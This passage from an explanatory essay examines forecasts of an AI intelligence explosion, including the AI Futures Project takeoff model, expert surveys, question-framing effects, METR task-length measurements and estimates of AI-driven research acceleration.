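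Two groups have tried to combine these considerations into forecasts of the whole process. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden start with how much more efficient AI systems have become at the same level of performance. They adjust this upwards to account for gains in capability, and express the result as an increase in the number of automated researchers working in parallel. Like the standard model, theirs holds the stock of chips constant.

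*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the AI Futures Project's model, which has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace all of a company's human programmers. The second ends with an AI system that matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. At that point AI research is fully automated. In the third stage, the systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence. They reach superintelligence during this stage, when they outperform the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best people and the median professional.

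The model has a separate stage for research taste because chips are scarce. Once AI can write code almost instantly, coding even faster helps little because experiments are waiting for chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The fastest explosions in the model usually happen when improvements in taste can keep the loop accelerating without better coding or more chips.

With Lifland's median estimates from December 2025, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. But the uncertainty is large, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. In the group's previous model, which was behind its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. The doublings shorten at least that quickly in only 17% of the newer simulations.

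A loop that slows down on taste alone can still lead to superintelligence in this model, because chips keep accumulating and coding still contributes a little. The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder, which Lifland raised to 30%. Growth in the chip supply is one reason these figures are higher than the standard model might suggest for a loop that usually doesn't sustain itself. Lifland's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was about two years, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was about a year and a half. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less for this period than for the date of the automated coder, because so few people have studied that period.

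Their window starts earlier than the one in Chan and colleagues' calculation, since an automated coder still lacks the research taste of the best people. It also ends at a level of capability instead of a pace of progress. So although the two years and the 17 months look similar, neither can be used to check the other.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after training, which is the delay Ord emphasises. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, made further adjustments to his own estimates. In a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months for the time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to allow for sequential steps that the model misses. He also cut short some of the slowest simulations, because the model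 leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production.

Forecasts for the automated coder have moved earlier over the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group reported slightly earlier dates again. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, below the model's 70% and nearly 90%, so his median was before 2030. In its autumn update, described above, the group forecast that AI research would probably be fully automated in 2027. That includes coding, so the automated coder would have to arrive by then too.

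The August version replaced a method that depended only on METR's task length. It is unclear what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. The group now also extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Its simplest calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. The group also derived a doubling time of three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after correcting for an unusually strong model. That would move the date to late 2027.

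All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because the same few people chose the parameters for each method. They tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland did see the results of the simple calculation before he set his uplift parameters.

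The August update also made the assumptions behind these dates consistent. Before then, the group's supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns unrelated to technology, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed none. All the group's forecasts, including those of the time from the automated coder to superintelligence, now assume development at full speed.

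## How does the choice of horizon change the forecast?

The durations in the growth model, such as 15 or 58 months for AI progress to become ten times as fast, start at full automation of AI research. Someone who trusts one of them can answer a question about a fixed window after automation without an opinion on when automation will happen. Someone who is sure that the acceleration takes 15 months, for example, would give almost 100% to "within two years of full automation" and almost 0% to "within one year".

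A forecaster given a calendar deadline must also estimate the date of full automation. The explosion is complete at T + D, where T is that date and D is how long the acceleration then takes. Both are uncertain, and a forecast for the end of 2030 is the probability that T + D falls before then.

### Counting back from the end of 2030

Subtracting the duration from the deadline gives the latest date at which full automation could happen and still meet the deadline. The table gives this date for the three cases of the growth model, counting the explosion as complete when AI progress is ten times as fast as today.

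| λ − β | r, if β is 1.01 | Time after full automation | Latest date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 15 months | September 2029 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 29 months | July 2028 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 58 months | February 2026 |

The date in the last row has passed, and AI research still needs people. Someone who believes that row should give almost 0% for the end of 2030, even if they are certain that an explosion will come eventually. Someone who believes the first row and gives full automation a 45% chance by September 2029 should answer 45%. The two can agree about when automation will happen, and they can agree that r is above 1 and that an explosion will follow automation.

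The dates are sensitive to the starting pace. Chan and colleagues assume that progress is at today's pace on the day of full automation. If it were already three times as fast, the case with λ − β of 0.1 would need about 15 months instead of 58 to reach ten times today's pace. Full automation in September 2029 would then be early enough in that case too.

Most forecasters are unsure which row is right. Suppose someone gives each row a one-third chance, and puts the chance of full automation at 45% by September 2029 and 30% by July 2028. Their forecast for the end of 2030 should be (45 + 30 + 0) ÷ 3, or 25%. Their forecast for the two years after full automation should be 33%, because only the 15-month case fits in that window, and for the five years after it should be 100%, because all three cases fit.

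This calculation assumes that the duration of the acceleration is independent of the date of automation, which may be wrong. Suppose automation is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027 or in the middle of 2029, and the acceleration is equally likely to take 12 or 30 months. The explosion then happens by the end of 2030 unless automation is late and the acceleration is slow.

| How the two are related | Complete by the end of 2029 | Complete by the end of 2030 |
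|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 75% |
| Early automation brings a fast acceleration | 50% | 50% |
| Early automation brings a slow acceleration | 0% | 100% |

All three rows have the same chances for the date and for the duration, so a forecaster who only estimates the two separately hasn't determined the answer.

The duration matters less for later deadlines. The difference between 15 and 58 months is about three and a half years. If the chance of full automation is rising by 1.5 percentage points a year around 2060, that difference changes the 2060 forecast by only about 5 points, compared with 45 points in the 2030 example.

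### Surveys with two windows

Since at least 2012, researchers surveying AI experts have asked about two elapsed windows, two years and thirty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 549 people, of whom 170 replied. It defines high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is easier to reach than the AI Impacts version of HLMI. Respondents had to assume that such a system will exist at some point, then give the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

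The medians were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The thirty-year median depended heavily on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in 2012, and their median was 90%. The median was 60% among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 50% among the most-cited AI authors. Across the four groups, the two-year medians ranged only from 5% to 15%.

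AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues three questions about an intelligence explosion. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave each respondent only one of them.

The first question is how likely the argument for an explosion is to be "broadly correct", meaning that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five probability ranges, and 299 answered in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 answers.

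| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Respondents' overall view of the argument hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In both years 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct. If we put every answer at the middle of its range, the average is about 43% in 2016 and 44% in 2023.

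In 2023, 298 respondents answered the question about technological speed-up. They assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and gave the chance that global technological improvement would then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence. The median was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

The question about superintelligence had 282 answers. It made the same assumption, but the event was machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". The medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine that matched people at a tiny fraction of the cost would count. Falling chip prices might produce such a machine within thirty years without an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues report the same medians for both questions in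 2016, except that the thirty-year median for superintelligence was 50%.

In all these surveys the forecast period starts when AI reaches human level on every task, including physical ones (HLMI), which could be years after AI systems take over AI research. If an explosion in AI research produces HLMI, much of the acceleration will be over before the two years begin. A respondent who expects this could reasonably give a low two-year probability. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how fast progress would be once AI research is fully automated.

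The 20% is an even worse estimate for a calendar deadline. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance that HLMI arrives by the end of 2027 and a dramatic speed-up follows within two years. The possibility of HLMI arriving in 2028 or 2029 adds a little to the chance of a speed-up by the end of 2029. This estimate is rough because different people answered the two questions, and those who expect HLMI early may also expect it to have faster effects.

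The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier again in the survey's next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite. Portfolio doesn't give new answers to the three explosion questions, so the evidence that the answers are stable ends in 2023.

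Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of the trigger moved 14 years earlier, while the expected time from trigger to explosion barely changed. A calendar forecast built from these answers would therefore have moved much earlier, almost entirely because of the trigger. Respondents may have learned much more about the pace of AI than about what follows human-level AI. Or they may have had no firm view of the aftermath in either year and chosen similar round numbers.

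### Does a constant yearly chance fit the answers?

A simple way to connect the two windows is to assume the same chance every year. If the yearly chance is 5%, the chance of no event in n years is 0.95ⁿ. The event then has a 9.8% chance of happening within two years and a 78.5% chance within thirty, close to Müller and Bostrom's medians of 10% and 75%.

For other pairs of answers, the table gives the yearly chance over the first two years and, if nothing has happened by then, over the remaining 28. If the two chances are equal, a constant yearly chance fits both answers.

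| Answers | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Yearly chance, years 1–2 | Yearly chance, years 3–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, median of all | 10% | 75% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, median of AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Müller and Bostrom, median of most-cited authors | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| AI Impacts 2023, superintelligence, median | 10% | 60% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
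| AI Impacts 2023, speed-up, median | 20% | 80% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| Müller and Bostrom, mean of all | 19% | 62% | 10.0% | 2.7% |

A constant yearly chance fits the first three rows well, which is odd if the respondents had an intelligence explosion in mind. The growth model suggests that the loop either accelerates within a few years or fades, so someone who believed it might put most of their probability just after the trigger, perhaps 50% within two years and 60% within thirty. None of the medians is that concentrated in the early years, though the yearly chance does fall by more than half in the AI Impacts question about speed-up.

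Medians can hide a split between respondents who expect a rapid jump and those who think it may never happen. Müller and Bostrom's mean for two years was almost twice the median, which requires a minority with much higher answers, while their mean for thirty years was lower than the median. If a sample includes both groups, the average yearly chance will start high and then drop, even if no single respondent expects that pattern.

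Asking about only two windows also leaves most of the probability curve unspecified. Someone who expects superintelligence about five years after the trigger and someone who expects it after 25 years can both answer 10% and 75%. A third window of five or ten years would separate them, and it would be more relevant to most decisions than the thirty-year window.

### "How likely by that year?" or "by what year?"

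A survey can give forecasters a year and ask for a probability, or give them a probability and ask for a year. In principle, both forms produce points on the same curve. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one form or the other and found that those given fixed years systematically expected milestones later.

Grace and colleagues report that, in the 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away (2057) among respondents given fixed years and 17 years away (2040) among those given fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The 17-year difference between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since the 2022 survey.

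Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers, before anyone fitted curves to them. These are the medians for HLMI:

| Given a probability, respondents named | Given a number of years, respondents named |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

The survey's answers imply either a 50% or a 30% chance within twenty years, depending on whether respondents had to fill in a year or a probability. The form of the question also changed the near-term forecast, with a 10% chance five years away in one form and ten in the other.

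It isn't clear why this happens. People may hesitate to give a high probability to something so momentous by a date someone else chose, but when they are given the probability, they have to name a date. The fixed-probability form has its own problem, because respondents who think HLMI may never arrive still have to enter a number of years for 90%. Some entered such large numbers that the mean answer was about 457,000 years.

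Many comparisons between forecasts of an explosion mix the two forms of question. The METR pilot asked for the probability of an acceleration before 2029, while the AI Futures Project publishes median dates. If the same effect applies, the pilot's answers would look more cautious than the project's even if everyone had the same beliefs. Professional forecasters may be less susceptible to the effect than surveyed researchers, but that is a guess. A careful survey would use both forms and publish the results separately as well as combined.

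### Every task or every occupation

The description of the trigger has an even larger effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. In 2023 the 1,714 answers about tasks put the 50% point in 2047, and the 774 answers about occupations put it in 2116. Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098 for the latest survey, so the gap has narrowed from 69 years to 56.

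Only the HLMI question assumed no major disruption, and the two questions also differed in what respondents had to think about first. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, they estimated when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap between the two forecasts.

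In a third method, respondents estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but each respondent judged only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer.

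Adamczewski prefers to treat the two descriptions as trying to ask about the same thing. His combined estimate gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He also found that people reporting on the survey have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the date for occupations.

In a forecast of an intelligence explosion, "within two years of human-level AI" can refer to a window that opens in the 2040s or one that opens in the twenty-second century. Someone who converts it to a calendar date has to choose between them, and that choice can affect the forecast more than anything they believe about the explosion itself.

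### When time passes and nothing happens

Every forecast with a calendar deadline needs revision as the deadline approaches. Let F(x) be the probability that the event happens by date x, as judged at the start. If it hasn't happened by date t, and nothing else has changed, the new probability for the deadline d is

(F(d) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t)).

The forecast for a two-stage event depends on whether the trigger has arrived. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives full automation a 12% chance of arriving in each coming year, spread evenly over the months, and is sure that the acceleration will then take 15 months. To finish by the end of 2030, the acceleration has to start by the end of September 2029, so the forecast is 12 + 12 + 9, or 33%. The table shows how this forecast changes if automation does not arrive, next to the same person's forecast for a window that always covers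 the next four years.

| Start of | Complete by the end of 2030 | Complete within the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | 33% |
| 2028 | 24% | 38% |
| 2029 | 12% | 43% |

The forecast for the fixed deadline falls and reaches zero in October 2029, fifteen months before the deadline. The forecast for the next four years rises, because the probability the forecaster had assigned to the quiet years moves to the remaining ones. Both changes follow from the same beliefs, so a newspaper could accurately report either that the forecaster had become more sceptical or that they had become more alarmed.

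Full automation has a 12% chance of arriving in 2027. If it does, the forecast for the end of 2030 jumps from 33% to 100%, and if it doesn't, the forecast drops to 24% by the start of 2028. The weighted average, 0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 23.9%, is still 33%. For a consistent forecaster, the most likely path is a gradual decline, balanced by a small chance of a large jump. Anyone who expects their probability to be lower on average next year should lower it now.

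Years without the event can also be evidence about the model. The forecaster in the example was sure of the 12%. Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The chance for the first year is then 11%. Five years without the event would have a probability of 33% if the yearly chance were 20%, and 90% if it were 2%. After five such years, the probability of the 20% hypothesis therefore falls from 50% to about 27%, and the chance for the sixth year is about 7%.

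Forecasters also get other news as time passes, and for AI that news has outweighed the effect of waiting. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and its distance from the survey shrank from 45 years to 18. If respondents had learned only that HLMI had not yet arrived, the date should have moved later. The shrinking distance also differs from the habit Müller and Bostrom mention of always predicting human-level AI about 25 years ahead. The group of respondents changes from one survey to the next, which could account for some of the movement, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the conferences they added in 2023 had views similar to the rest.

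Individual forecasters have moved their dates back and forth. Kokotajlo brought his date for the automated coder forward in 2026, and by November he thought the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him. Such reversals don't indicate bad forecasting. If anything, a date that slips by exactly one year every year would be more suspicious, because the forecaster should have predicted the delay.

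### One year, ten years or thirty

If the deadline is one to three years away, the acceleration itself would take up much of the available time. Even in the 15-month case, full automation would have to happen by September 2027 to meet a deadline at the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how close AI companies already are to full automation and whether they pause, so near-term indicators such as the measured pace of research are valuable. The question resolves soon, but a single "no" is little evidence of forecasting skill, and a "yes" would come too late for anyone to prepare.

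Over five to ten years, the date of full automation becomes the main source of disagreement, and r determines whether the acceleration fits into the time left after that date. Over thirty years or more, a few years' difference in the automation date or the length of the acceleration hardly matters, and the answer depends mostly on whether an explosion is possible at all and whether people prevent it.

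Even with a short elapsed window of two years, nobody can score the forecast until two years after the trigger, and the question never resolves if the trigger never happens. The spans in the table are calendar deadlines counted from the day of the forecast.

| Span | What dominates the answer | Can anyone score it in time to be useful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | How close full automation is now, the speed of the first months after it, and pauses | Yes, though one "no" says little about skill and a "yes" leaves no time to prepare |
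| 5 to 10 years | The date of full automation, then r and the limits on chips and experiments | Partly, since forecasters can score earlier steps such as automated coding along the way |
| 30 years or more | Whether an explosion is possible, whether people prevent it, and how the question defines the event | No, except through shorter questions linked to it |

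## What evidence bears on a deadline one to five years away?

For a deadline between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031, the evidence covers four parts of the loop: which research tasks AI systems can do, how much of the companies' research they actually do, whether this speeds up research, and whether faster research leads to better AI systems sooner. A large gain in one part can produce only a small gain in the next.

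### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's task length, which it calls a time horizon, is the best-known measure of what AI systems can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system attempts each task six times. Systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a system's chance of success is 50%.

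A system's task length is measured by how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies widely from one task to another. GPT-5's task length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained, and the people METR times don't know the project beforehand. METR therefore compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

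The length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the doubling time depends on the years and tasks measured. Chan and colleagues put it at about seven months at first and about three months since 2024. In January, METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for the same AI systems. The new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

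The highest task-length estimates are the least reliable. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, gives the model's task length as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so at six attempts each, all the direct evidence on tasks of this length comes from about 30 attempts.

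Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier increase exaggerates how fast AI systems were improving.

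*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result bears directly on how far away full automation is.

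### Month-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues say that, if the three-month doubling time continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take people several months. They don't give a starting task length, but we can use 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (technical report) for Mythos Preview.

A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the starting value, so task length has to double about 3.3 times to reach it. That takes 10 months if each doubling takes three months, and 23 months if each takes seven. Reaching three months of work, or 480 hours, requires 4.9 doublings, which take 15 or 34 months. The table also includes METR's doubling time of 131 days.

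| Doubling time | One-month tasks | Three-month tasks | Task length in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | February 2027 | July 2027 | More than 3 years |
| 131 days | June 2027 | January 2028 | 6 to 7 months |
| 7 months | March 2028 | February 2029 | 1.3 months |

Lengthening the doubling time from three months to seven delays the date for one-month tasks by 13 months and the date for three-month tasks by almost 20. Chan and colleagues' figure of "several months" by mid-2028 is cautious compared with the trend they cite, which would give tasks of more than three years by then. Their figure is closest to the row for a 131-day doubling time.

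The extrapolation makes several assumptions:

- Task length keeps doubling at the same rate. It could speed up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says many people expect this, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over weeks should manage months too. It could also slow down if companies can't keep adding chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that if the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of task length. Using OpenAI's own projections of its spending, they put one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model assumes that computing power for experiments is the only limit on algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-driven explosion from the start.
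- The starting value is right. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, or 8 months at the fastest rate in the table and 19 at the slowest.
- Each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian's results suggest that this is roughly true above 30 minutes, but there is very little data above 16 hours.
- Success half the time is enough. A company might not want to hand over a month-long project at those odds. Whitfill and colleagues found longer delays at 80% reliability, with one-month tasks arriving seven years later than the simple trend implies.
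- Success on tasks that a computer can check carries over to research. METR's *Notes* include a finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Even if all of these hold, an AI system that can complete month-long tasks may not be able to run a research programme. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa published a simple eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures model. His model put 99% automation of AI research around 2032, about five years later than the AI Futures Project's autumn forecast of full automation in 2027.

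### How much of the work AI does

AI systems are doing a growing share of the companies' research, according to the companies' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

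These two numbers measure very different things. If a researcher designs an experiment and has an AI system write the program for it, all of the code counts as the AI's, though the researcher still did the thinking. The 26% is closer to a measure of full automation, and it rose very fast. An S-shaped curve through the two points would reach 90% in January 2027 and 99% in April. But we can't tell from two points whether the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the first 26%, and the work that people keep until last is probably the hardest.

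OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says that almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas involves AI "to different degrees depending on the task". Asking a chatbot one question about a design would count as such use. OpenAI has also reported, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. This shows how much computing power OpenAI is willing to devote to AI labour, but not how much research it gets in return.

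These figures aren't comparable between companies, so a forecaster should compare each company's figures only with its own earlier ones, and only while the company defines them the same way.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The measures that cover more of the job show smaller gains, as we would expect if AI speeds up coding more than the rest of the work.

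In a standard economic model, producing eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^s, where s is coding's share of the work. If s is a third, output doubles. Kwa argues from similar assumptions that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. But the calculation assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old, and people may write and merge more low-value code when it takes less effort to produce.

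AI performance also varies greatly between kinds of research work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at making research decisions, models released in 2025 did better 50% of the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This is some evidence that AI is getting better at research judgment, although results on METR's November tasks show that it still needs to improve a lot.

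The strongest evidence about a whole research programme is METR's November study of Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project drew on for its latest forecast. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR spent 11 weeks on interviews, confidential research and data about unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of this acceleration, but stressed that this figure is uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

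METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training without human help, but it found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next. He estimates a speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that is too much to infer from one change of pace. Anthropic's system cards had earlier estimated the speed-up at no less than 1.5 and then at about 1.7. The latest increase came from adding internal models to the data, so the sequence doesn't show that progress sped up further in those weeks.

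Still, the finding surprised METR's own team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A forecast should move more when a result surprises experts.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If that threshold is a twofold acceleration, according to the LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line, the study's estimate of 1.9 is just below it, and the interval extends well above and below it. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold pace, far above the interval, though nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI.

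### Overall progress

The final part of the loop is whether AI itself is improving faster. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), METR's task length and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, so acceleration alone isn't evidence that AI is doing the research.

The answer can also depend on the index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's own index contains more coding and long tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's, because he thinks coding skills matter more for starting the loop. But a company's index is harder for outsiders to verify.

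The twofold pace can be roughly compared with the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot survey. Cunningham and colleagues treat the Epoch index as rising in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If so, moving up the index 1.9 times as fast means raising the yearly growth factor of effective compute to the power of 1.9, while the pilot's event requires the power of 3. Anthropic may be closer to that event than 1.9 suggests, because the pilot's baseline was 2018 to 2024 and progress since then has probably been faster. However, the event requires two years at the threefold pace, and Anthropic has kept up its lower pace for about one year.

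### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A loop can double the pace of progress without being able to keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it could, assuming that companies stop adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress)

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

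The return to research corresponds to r, but research effort here includes computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from the relationship between the index and training compute. The middle quantity then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining a point on the index takes about 15% better algorithms, which take about 15% more research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15% to make the next one possible.

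To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is right, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The product of the three quantities is then a little below 0.6. For the product to reach 1, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points.

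The true gain is probably lower than 9%, because the fourfold figure is in doubt and because people's labour is only part of what goes into research, so research effort rises less than their productivity does. But the return to research could be higher than 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year in pretraining alone, and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year across all of training. If research effort still triples each year, we can calculate the return that each estimate implies.

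| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain needed per point | Is a fourfold productivity gain enough? | Is a twofold gain enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | No (9%) | No (4%) |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | No (9%) | No (4%) |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes (9%) | No (4%) |

Companies now run far more coding models, so research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would push the required gain back up. The conclusion that the feedback isn't strong enough yet is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

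The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and then to four times its starting level over the next eight, the gain would have been about 5% per point in the first half and 13% in the second, with the same overall average of 9%. In a July note, METR (2026) named the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the calculation. METR described the numbers as "very loose" and said it can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

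Passing the threshold might speed up growth only temporarily. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI can speed up only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half.

### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, public records of discoveries should show it. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected as many of these records as they could find. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports different results in three fields.

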